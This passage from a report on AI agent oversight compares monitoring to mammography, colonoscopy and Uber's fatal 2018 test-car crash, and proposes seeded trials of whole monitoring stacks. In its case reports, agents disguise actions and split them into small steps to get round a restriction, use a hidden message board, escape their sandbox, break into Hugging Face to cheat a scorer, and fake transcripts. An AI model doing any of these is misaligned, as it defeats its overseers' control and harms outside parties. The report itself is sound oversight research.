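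With CAD, the 19 radiologists identified 42.1 percent of the cancers instead of 32.2 percent, but they also recalled 23.9 percent of the healthy cases instead of 16.9 percent. They could have produced the same change by recalling people more readily. We can check this by assuming that healthy and cancerous cases follow bell curves of equal width and calculating how far apart the curves are for a given reader. This distance, known as d′, was 0.50 standard deviations without CAD and 0.51 with it. For the seven American facilities, it was 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 afterwards. CAD seems to have lowered radiologists' threshold for recalling a woman without making them better at telling who had cancer.

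CAD may also have changed which cancers radiologists found. At the seven facilities, the share of detected cancers that were ductal carcinoma in situ rose from 28 to 37 percent. This early form hasn't spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy* reported that Lehman and colleagues also found more of these cancers with CAD, but no more invasive ones. In the older experiment, CAD marked both visible clusters of calcium specks, a common sign of this early form, but only 16 of 41 denser patches of tissue. A monitor that is best at spotting minor problems could similarly draw reviewers' attention away from serious ones.

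CAD looked better when it replaced a person than when it was added to a radiologist who would otherwise have worked alone, as in most of the American evidence. Britain normally has two people read each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised English trial from 2008, concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers.

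### The Swedish trial

Sweden also uses two readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results of MASAI, a trial of whether newer AI could take over much of the second reader's work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

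In the AI group, software gave each woman's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores and the software's marks, and they decided whom to recall. In the interim results, this arrangement cut readings by 44 percent, from 200 per 100 women to roughly 112, so about one woman in eight still had two readers.

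The first row of this table follows from the published figures for sensitivity and interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings.

| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did much less reading, yet the system found more cancers and raised no more false alarms. The trial didn't measure how carefully each radiologist read, and a radiologist reading alone who saw a risk score of 2 may well have skimmed. But the sensitivity figure already accounts for skimming, because any interval cancer missed as a result counts against the AI group.

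The evidence that women were better off is weaker. Interval cancers were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the statistical uncertainty ranges from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20 percent worse on this measure, and it did.

Sensitivity also slightly overstates the benefit of AI. Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Screening found 1.4 more per 1,000 women in the AI group, so about 1.4 fewer should eventually have appeared after screening. In the roughly two years of follow-up, only 0.2 fewer did. Some of the extra cancers were therefore probably slow-growing ones that would have caused symptoms much later or never, and sensitivity counts each of them as a success.

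In MASAI, unlike with CAD, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for cancers in situ. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 compared with 48), though differences of this size could be due to chance.

MASAI used the AI's scores to decide which mammograms a second radiologist should read, while CAD marked most healthy images. MASAI's software was also nearly two decades newer. We can't tell how much each difference contributed, because MASAI didn't compare the same software used in different ways.

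### When the AI is wrong

Radiologists may fail to correct an AI's mistakes even when overall results are good. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

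| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. At these rates, with 12 wrong suggestions in 40, the inexperienced group would get about 62 percent of ratings right and the very experienced group about 71 percent. We can't tell whether they would have done better or worse alone, because the study didn't compare these results with unaided reading, a limitation Diagnostic Imaging reported. A wrong rating is also not always a missed cancer, since some wrong suggestions made an image seem more suspicious than it was.

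A smaller study published in July 2026 did include unaided reading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten people read mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The final test set had 60 cases. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. But on 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent. The readers could evidently dismiss false marks, but they were reassured when the AI marked nothing.

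The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the AI missed, readers paused to look at points in the image 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without AI, and each pause was slightly shorter. These differences seem too small to explain a 32 percentage point fall in sensitivity. As in the circuit-board experiment, people may have looked almost as much but done less with what they saw.

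A loss this large is still compatible with MASAI's results. Suppose radiologists' sensitivity rises by 10 points on the cancers an AI marks and falls by 32 points on the cancers it misses. Total sensitivity then rises if the AI marks more than 76 percent of cancers and falls if it marks fewer. The same automation bias can therefore do little harm when the AI misses few cancers but outweigh the benefit when it misses many.

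### Colonoscopy with and without AI

All of these studies measured people while they had the machine's help, but people who get used to a machine may also do worse when it isn't there. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the live video.

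*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. From then on, the tool was automatically on during some days and off during others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without the tool.

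When the tool was on, the figure was 25.3 percent. In a trial covering only those later months, AI would therefore have appeared to improve detection, even though doctors using it found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. But if the drop from the rate before AI is real and AI caused it, adding a machine checker reduced total detection. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that other randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because doctors who use it on some patients may become less careful with patients in the comparison group.

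There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the tool was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, so the doctors may have been rushing, but nobody recorded how long they spent inspecting each bowel.

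The later patients were also slightly younger, and doctors found adenomas in 14.8 percent of patients under 60, compared with 35.6 percent of older ones. The decline remained after adjusting for sex and for being over 60, but that adjustment ignores age differences within each age group. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37 percent of patients.

The decline was also uneven. The five female doctors, who did about a quarter of the procedures, went from finding adenomas in 37.5 percent of patients to 22.4 percent, while the 14 male doctors went from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. The women account for about two-thirds of the drop in detections. It is hard to see why AI would affect them so much more, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that part of the drop at the centres with the highest initial rates may have been a return to normal.

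It also isn't clear that patients were worse off. The number of advanced adenomas (the ones most likely to become cancer) found per colonoscopy didn't change. Doctors found six cancers before the tool was introduced and eight in the later colonoscopies without it. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the missing adenomas being mostly less dangerous ones.

Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using AI on other days, so they may have got used to paying less attention. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this kind of change "skill reallocation", in which people practise less at what a machine does reliably and put their effort elsewhere. They argue that it becomes unsafe only if an institution lets people lose the abilities they need when the machine fails. They recommend regular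 work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. In their published reply to letters, Budzyń and colleagues said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and wanted rigorous trials to follow.

### Later studies of lost skill

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

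| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After losing it, neither group did significantly worse than before they had used it. But the experienced doctors' results are still consistent with a fall of about five percentage points, almost as large as the Polish one.

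The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were alternating between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI's effect on people's behaviour may fade once they no longer have it. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to people who review agents, because their monitor is usually running.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms for three years. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI didn't decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the results reassuring but pointed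 out that the study covered only one hospital and that the team included developers of the AI.

Henry and East (2026), in a letter titled *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors in the Japanese study had found invasive cancer more often without AI than with it. They suggested that AI might distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team gave the rates as 1.8 percent without AI and 0.7 percent with it, although the 31 cancers they counted without AI would be only 1.3 percent of that group. They thought the two groups probably differed in some way the matching hadn't captured. That seems more likely, because the cancers averaged two centimetres across and would have been hard for even a distracted doctor to miss. Both sides agree that nobody yet knows whether finding more adenomas with AI prevents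 cancer.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, still found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. Loss of skill is therefore a possibility worth taking seriously, but there is too little evidence to assume that AI monitors cause it.

### What MASAI had that agent monitoring lacks

MASAI could measure the whole system because cancer is common enough and occurs at a fairly stable rate. Screening or a later diagnosis found cancer in roughly seven of every 1,000 women. If a screening programme found only half the usual number, its managers would suspect a problem. A company running AI agents doesn't know how many harmful actions to expect, and the number may change with every new model. After a week without alerts, it can't tell whether its agents behaved well or its monitor failed. If one action in 100,000 is harmful,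 a trial with as many actions as MASAI had women would contain about one harmful action, too few for a comparison without planted test cases.

Missed cancers also tend to become apparent later. MASAI waited about two years and then counted the interval cancers, regardless of what the AI or the radiologists had concluded at screening. A deleted database becomes apparent much sooner. But if an agent copies a password or puts a subtle weakness into a program, the company may never find out. It can have experts investigate a sample of past actions, as Sophos did with its closed alerts, but those experts may miss the same things the first reviewers missed.

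Reading mammograms is also a specialist's job. Radiologists train for years, see the same kind of image thousands of times and have no other task while they read. An agent's commands differ from one project to the next, and the person approving them often has other work. The closest equivalent to MASAI's readers would be a dedicated security team.

Tumours don't adapt to the software that looks for them, so MASAI's software could work about as well at the end of the trial as at the beginning. Someone attacking an AI agent can try different approaches until one gets past the monitor, and an agent whose training rewards it for passing review may learn to do the same. A miss rate measured on last year's attacks may therefore be much lower than this year's. The monitor and the agent also change with each new release, while MASAI tested a single AI system. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive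 AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies that system as Transpara version 1.7.0.

Unlike most agent monitoring, the Swedish arrangement also had at least one radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest risk scores, so the AI could never clear a woman by itself. A company could copy this. With Claude Code's auto mode, the user normally sees none of the actions that the classifier allows. MASAI is good evidence that one person with an AI can do better than two people, but much weaker evidence for letting an AI clear cases that no person will read.

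## Case reports: OpenAI's agents in 2026 and Uber's test car in 2018

Companies that run AI agents rarely have a count of missed harms like the one in the Swedish mammography trial, but they can publish figures on their own monitoring and, after an accident, an account of who noticed what. In 2026, OpenAI described the monitor on its internal coding agents and published figures on it. Later that year, after some of its agents had broken into another company's servers, it listed the warnings its staff had received before the break-in. In an older accident, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and outside investigators found that complacency played a part.

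### A thousand alerts from tens of millions of sessions

By March 2026, OpenAI had been monitoring its internal coding agents for five months. The monitor, which ran on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model, had reviewed tens of millions of sessions, Tarre reported. Less than 0.1 percent of the agents' traffic went unmonitored, mostly in custom or local set-ups. No real session received the highest severity rating. About 1,000 sessions received a moderate rating, and OpenAI passed these to its safety and security staff. Many of these sessions came from employees deliberately provoking misbehaviour to test the system.

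OpenAI didn't give an exact number of sessions. Staff saw one in 20,000 (0.005 percent) if there were 20 million, or one in 80,000 if there were 80 million. These figures leave out the less severe cases, so the share would be higher if people also read some of those.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day. One person could review them all even at an hour each, so these alerts alone can hardly have worn anyone out. But the low number doesn't prove that the agents behaved well, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real traffic.

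Reading unflagged sessions at random would not have settled whether the monitor was missing serious misbehaviour. If it had missed such misbehaviour in one session in 100,000, there would have been 300 such sessions out of 30 million. Staff who read 1,000 unflagged sessions, doubling their workload, would have had about a 1 percent chance of finding even one. OpenAI said it needed targeted tests instead.

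OpenAI had some evidence that the monitor worked well. The monitor had flagged every session that employees separately reported, and others that OpenAI thought would have gone unnoticed. But the number of employee reports isn't public, and employees mostly report what is easy to notice, which is probably also easy for the monitor to detect. The monitor also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI said this test was easier than real work in several respects.

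In one case the monitor caught, an agent that had been denied access to something tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised its actions and split the work into small steps so that none looked suspicious on its own, then gave up and used a permitted method. A person reviewing those steps one at a time could easily have approved them all. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this behaviour, and similar incidents became less common after it changed the instructions.

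Even with the reported coverage, as many as 30,000 sessions could have gone unmonitored if there were 30 million in total. That is 30 times the number of moderate alerts. The coverage figure also applied only to internal coding work, not to tests of new models, and the break-in began in one of those tests.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off safeguards it uses in its public products.

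OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But the agents found they could leave notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software, and they used it as a message board. They also found ways to reach the internet through it. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the board in July and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

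OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this. The table follows the chronology that OpenAI gave in its technical report.

| Date | What staff or their tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on doing both in June |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity on the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
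| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of the software service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving the service's credentials | Staff began stopping the test runs five and a half hours later |

The break-in took place between July 11 and July 13, two weeks after on-call staff let the June run continue. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

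OpenAI's tools did not alert anyone to the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's security team and AI agents with detecting and stopping the attack.

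The alert on July 19 concerned a separate attack, on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised on July 20 that the two companies were probably dealing with the same intruder. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had been unaware of the Hugging Face breach for about a week.

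OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In an article published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have" led to one.

### Why the warnings didn't stop the tests

Part of the failure was that OpenAI did not run its monitors on these evaluations. The monitors read agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work. Fatigue or complacency among the people who read the alerts can't explain this gap, because the monitors sent no alerts about these evaluations.

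The decision on June 27 was a different kind of failure, because people received the alert and traced it to the right source, but then advised against stopping the run. OpenAI hasn't explained why. ExploitGym asks agents to find and exploit flaws in software, so the responders may have taken suspicious network activity for a normal part of the test. In that case they treated it as a benign trigger, like the attack alarms that went off whenever a shop sold a "drop table". Or they may have seen that something was wrong but underestimated it. OpenAI hasn't said how many other alerts these people were handling, so it's too early to call this alert fatigue.

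On July 5, staff took the damaged service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. But by July 8, about a day after the tests resumed, the agents were on the internet again through a weakness nobody had known about. The repair had fixed one software flaw but had not changed the agents' tendency to look for others.

One team had seen the agents' message board in late May, and responders came across it again on June 27. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know on July 5 about the board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the board, and by the afternoon of July 8 the agents had made another.

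Suppose staff initially put the chance that the agents are seriously out of control at 1 percent, and each warning is five times as likely if the agents are out of control as if they aren't. Someone who knows of only one warning should raise the estimate to about 5 percent. Someone who knows of all three should raise it to 56 percent, provided that the warnings are independent evidence. Repairing the fault and carrying on might be reasonable at 5 percent, but hardly anyone would do it at 56 percent. Three teams that each know of one warning could therefore each make a defensible decision and together miss a danger that would have been obvious to someone who knew of all three.

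OpenAI's staff might have felt safe enough to be careless because the company monitored its agents elsewhere or had tested the sandbox, but its accounts contain no evidence either way. The tests lacked a reasoning monitor, which suggests that they had too little automated oversight. The decision on June 27 suggests that another monitor would have helped only if people had acted on its alerts.

### Would the current monitor have prevented it?

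OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

A monitor could probably have detected the activity, because the agents were often open about it in their reasoning. One wrote that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized". Wijk and colleagues found that many agents wanted to alter the records of their actions to fool the automatic scorer, but didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning.

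More than 50 agents found the new message board within a few hours of the first message on July 8. If a monitor had an independent 5 percent chance of flagging each agent, it would have had a 92 percent chance of flagging at least one of 50. The first message came about two and a half days before the first breach of Hugging Face's servers, so a monitor could plausibly have given more than a day's warning.

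But OpenAI made the claim after the event. For its review of past training and test runs, it had made its monitor better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved in this incident. It doesn't say how many of those improvements are in the monitor it now uses. If they are included, the monitor did well on these records partly because its developers had already studied them. Running the March version on the July records would be a fairer test, because nobody had adjusted that version to fit them.

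A claim about detection also needs a false alarm rate, and OpenAI didn't give one. The July tests involved tens of thousands of agents, all instructed to hack something. If 30,000 agents took part and the monitor wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, staff would have received 300 false pages from this evaluation alone. What happened to the June 27 warning could also have happened to a real warning among those pages.

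The monitor might also have received false information. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully faked small parts of about 7 percent of the evaluated transcripts, for example by making it appear that they had run a different command. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. Both statements could be true if the investigators' transcripts differed from those logs. If the transcripts and logs were the same, a monitor that reads only actions would be easier to fool than one that also reads the reasoning.

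Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked the claim. Wijk and colleagues' work didn't cover the company's investigation or its planned improvements, and they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI ran Codex's auto-review on some of the records and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested, but the company called those experiments preliminary.

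The largest uncertainty is how people would have responded to the page. On June 27, they had two weeks' notice instead of one day's, but the run still continued. OpenAI's claim covers only what the monitor would have flagged, and the failure in June came after the flag.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that addresses this part of the problem. Its reasoning monitors now feed a system designed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

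Under the new rule, a run stops unless someone can show that the alert is wrong, whereas in June the run continued because nobody was convinced that it had to stop. If a pause costs $20,000 in lost work and a break-in costs $20 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real is above 0.1 percent.

The rule could have saved hours on July 19. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other stored secrets at 14:43, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. Under the rule, staff would have paused the tests by 13:03, even if they had taken the full 30 minutes to receive the alert and another 30 to consider it. That would have been an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. Some of the secrets were credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so a longer delay might have given the agents a chance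 to interfere with the monitoring.

But the rule, as OpenAI describes it, applies to severe alerts from the reasoning monitors, and the July 19 alert came from an ordinary security tool. The company says it is also working out when security signals should trigger an escalation. Until it does, an alert like the one in June might not trigger the rule's time limit.

The outcome also depends on what counts as a false alarm. The responders in June knew the activity was real. If they believed it was harmless because the agents were taking a hacking test, they could have dismissed the alert within half an hour and still have complied with the rule. If false alarms are common, people who have to justify every pause may get used to finding such explanations quickly.

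A wrong severity rating could keep the rule from applying. No real coding session reached the top rating in the five months before March. If OpenAI had applied the same scale and rule then, none of those sessions would have required anyone to consider a pause. The company is working on software that would end a test when nobody responds to a page, and it eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without human involvement. An automatic shutdown would remove the risk that people dismiss a correct alert, but every false alarm would stop work.

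### How often staff let a warning pass

The Hugging Face incident shows that people at a leading AI company can receive a correct warning about their agents, understand much of it and still let the agents continue. We can't estimate from this incident how often that happens.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident in November 2026. According to the lawsuit, company officials told the attorney general's office that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was working to address the problem, which it said "every major AI lab" faced (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

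Even if the lawsuit's count of 80 is right, we can't calculate how often OpenAI lost control of its agents without knowing how many tests it ran. We would also need to know how serious each loss of control was. To judge OpenAI's human reviewers, we would need to know how many of the 80 cases began with a warning that someone dismissed, and how often someone stopped the agents in time to prevent an incident.

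OpenAI published a 37-page report on this incident because it ended in a break-in. There is no such report when staff dismiss an alert and nothing bad follows. The record of June 27 could look the same whether the on-call staff had wrongly dismissed one alert out of two or one out of 500. In the first case they would need replacing or retraining, while in the second they would be doing better than almost any reviewers in the experiments.

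Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer. We know which three signals mattered, but the staff received them over six weeks, along with an unknown number of other signals.

### Uber's test car

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian, as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. A human operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The driving system corresponds to an AI agent and the operator to its human reviewer.

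The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because of visual distraction throughout the trip, The Nation Thailand reported. The operator was probably streaming video, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*.

The driving system detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, according to KQED's description of the board's preliminary report. At 1.3 seconds before impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard. But Uber kept emergency braking disabled while the computer was driving and relied on the operator to intervene.

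The Volvo also had factory-installed collision warning and automatic braking, but both were off during the test, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*. Uber had earlier cut the operators in each car from two to one. In its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB found that this change had given the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard against inattention by that operator.

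The board called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also criticised Uber for failing to recognise this risk and having no adequate way to deal with it. Complacency was therefore only one of the things that had weakened oversight.

Suppose an attentive operator prevents 80 percent of collisions, a second operator prevents half of those that remain, and the Volvo's own braking prevents half of the rest. Five percent of collisions then still happen. If complacency cuts the first operator's success rate to 40 percent, 15 percent happen. If the company also removes the second operator and turns off the braking, 60 percent happen. In this hypothetical example, removing the other safeguards increases collisions more than the operator's complacency does.

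A company could make the same mistake by dropping older checks when it installs an AI monitor. Someone who studied only how attentive the remaining reviewers were would then underestimate the loss of oversight.

The crash cannot show how much less carefully the operator watched because the car was driving itself. People also look at their phones in ordinary cars, and the investigators had no record of the same person making the same trip without automation. But a driver who has to steer could not watch video throughout a 19-minute trip without soon leaving the lane, so automation at least made such a long lapse possible. Complacency led students in the laboratory to miss a few gauges, and the Tempe crash shows that people can also stop checking when someone's life depends on it.

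The Uber case is weaker evidence about AI monitors, because Uber had not added a second system to check the first. The operator received no signal that another system had already looked for pedestrians and found none. Her situation most resembles that of a programmer who supervises an agent directly and has stopped reading what it does.

The NTSB recommended that states require companies to plan for inattentive operators before testing such cars on public roads. It also wanted federal regulators to check whether companies were adequately monitoring their operators' attention. Uber could already do this by reviewing recordings of its operators at work, but the board found that supervisors rarely reviewed them.

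## Testing a whole monitoring stack

A company that runs AI agents can test whether its reviewers are paying attention before an accident happens, rather than finding out afterward, as Uber did. It can make an agent appear to do something dangerous, then record whether anyone stops it and how long that takes.

A monitor's score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test cases, doesn't show how much harm the whole monitoring stack prevents. Suppose a monitor flags 90 percent of harmful actions, and 95 percent of those alerts reach someone on duty. That person recognises 70 percent of them as serious and halts 80 percent of those actions before they do damage. The stack then prevents only about 48 percent of the harm. The benchmark measures only the first of these steps, so it would not have predicted that OpenAI's staff would let their tests continue after the warning on June 27.

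A test of the whole stack has to start when the agent acts and end when someone or something stops it, or when it is too late to do so. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers did part of this, but the testers never worked with the classifier in place, so the study couldn't show whether the classifier made them less careful.

### A trial with three groups

To measure that effect, a company could randomly assign its review teams to three groups. In the first, people review the agents' actions without a monitor. In the second, the monitor works alone and blocks or pauses whatever it flags. In the third, people and the monitor work together as they normally would. If the third group stops fewer harmful actions than the first, adding the monitor has reduced total oversight. If it stops no more than the second, the people are adding nothing. Gaube and colleagues call it "synergy" when people and an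 AI do better together than either does alone, and treat this as a more demanding standard than having people catch the AI's errors or take over when it fails.

If the same person works with the monitor on Monday and without it on Tuesday, habits from Monday might carry over, as Budzyń and colleagues suspected of doctors who used AI on some days and not on others. Assigning whole teams to work with or without the monitor avoids most of this problem, though it is harder than assigning sessions and requires more people.

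The group without a monitor still needs protection from real attacks. The monitor can run silently and send its alerts to a small standby team, which steps in only when the danger is real. This also shows the company which actions the monitor would have flagged.

All three groups receive the same seeded tests. In a seeded test, the company places a harmless imitation of a dangerous action among the normal work to see whether anyone catches it. For example, an agent might try to delete an empty copy of a customer database or send out a password that doesn't work.

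Some of the tests should be ones that the monitor usually misses. If they all come from the monitor's own benchmark, reviewers will have little left to find and will look superfluous. The company can also withhold the monitor's alert for a small random share of the tests it detects. If the third group catches far fewer of these tests than the group without a monitor, reviewers are probably treating the absence of an alert as a sign of safety. Withholding alerts too often would spoil the test, because reviewers who noticed the monitor failing would start to check more carefully.

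Deliberately including many tests that the monitor is likely to fail makes the overall score misleading. Suppose half of the tests are of kinds the monitor usually misses, but those kinds make up only a tenth of real harmful actions. A stack that stops 20 percent of those kinds and 95 percent of the rest will stop 57.5 percent of the tests but 87.5 percent of the real harmful actions. Since nobody knows the real mix, the company should report the 20 and 95 percent rates separately. The lower rate may matter more if the actions the monitor usually misses include the most damaging ones.

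For each test, the company records whether anyone or anything stopped the action, how long that took and whether there was an alert. How often people catch actions without an alert is the best measure of how much they still check the agents' work themselves. Average response times are less useful, because a ten-minute response may save most of the data in a slow theft but is too late for a deletion. Each test therefore needs its own deadline, set in advance. The company also has to count how often people or the monitor halt harmless work, since a team could pass every test by stopping everything.

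The company can use these counts to check whether the condition for a net loss is met. The first group gives the share of harmful actions that people catch unaided, and the third gives the shares they catch with and without an alert.

### Why it should run for months

Reviewers who start a trial carefully may become careless by the sixth month. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, and the people who reviewed agents' code in Yu and colleagues' study changed their habits over months. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention. A company could test this by giving half the teams in the third group shorter shifts.

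Loss of skill needs a separate check, because someone who notices less while working with a monitor may be relying on it rather than losing skill. The company could switch off the third group's monitor for a day at the start of the trial and again at the end, then compare the change in that group's performance with the change in the first group's. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, recommends regular work without AI in any case, just as pilots have to fly periodically without the autopilot.

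The company should let the agents' workload change during the trial. If managers respond to the monitor by giving agents more tasks or wider access, that is one of the monitor's effects, and a trial that prevented it would underestimate expected damage. The company should log how many actions the agents take, what they have permission to do and how long they run unattended.

Seeded tests measure the share of harmful actions the stack stops, but not how many harmful actions the agents attempt in real use. The company should therefore keep looking for damage that comes to light later, as the MASAI trial did with cancers, whether or not its monitor or reviewers flagged the action.

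### How many tests are enough

The number of seeded tests needed to estimate a detection rate p to within a margin d, with 95 percent confidence, is about

1.96² · p(1 − p) / d².

Estimating a detection rate of 90 percent to within 5 percentage points takes 138 tests. Showing that misses are very rare takes more. A stack that missed 1 percent of tests would have about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 without a miss, so a perfect score on 300 tests puts the miss rate below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. A single miss would raise that limit to about 1.6 percent.

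| Aim | Number needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a 90% detection rate to within 5 points | 138 seeded tests |
| Show that the miss rate is below about 1% | 300 seeded tests with no misses |
| Detect a fall from 80% to 70% between two groups | 290 seeded tests in each group |
| Detect a fall from 90% to 85% between two groups | 680 seeded tests in each group |
| Find at least one real harmful action, if 1 in 10,000 is harmful | 30,000 random reviews |

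The two comparisons between groups assume the company wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The last row gives a 95 percent chance of finding a real case. At two minutes per action, reading 300 seeded tests takes ten hours. Reviewing 30,000 actions would take 1,000 hours, and the auditors would still have to recognise the harmful action when they saw it.

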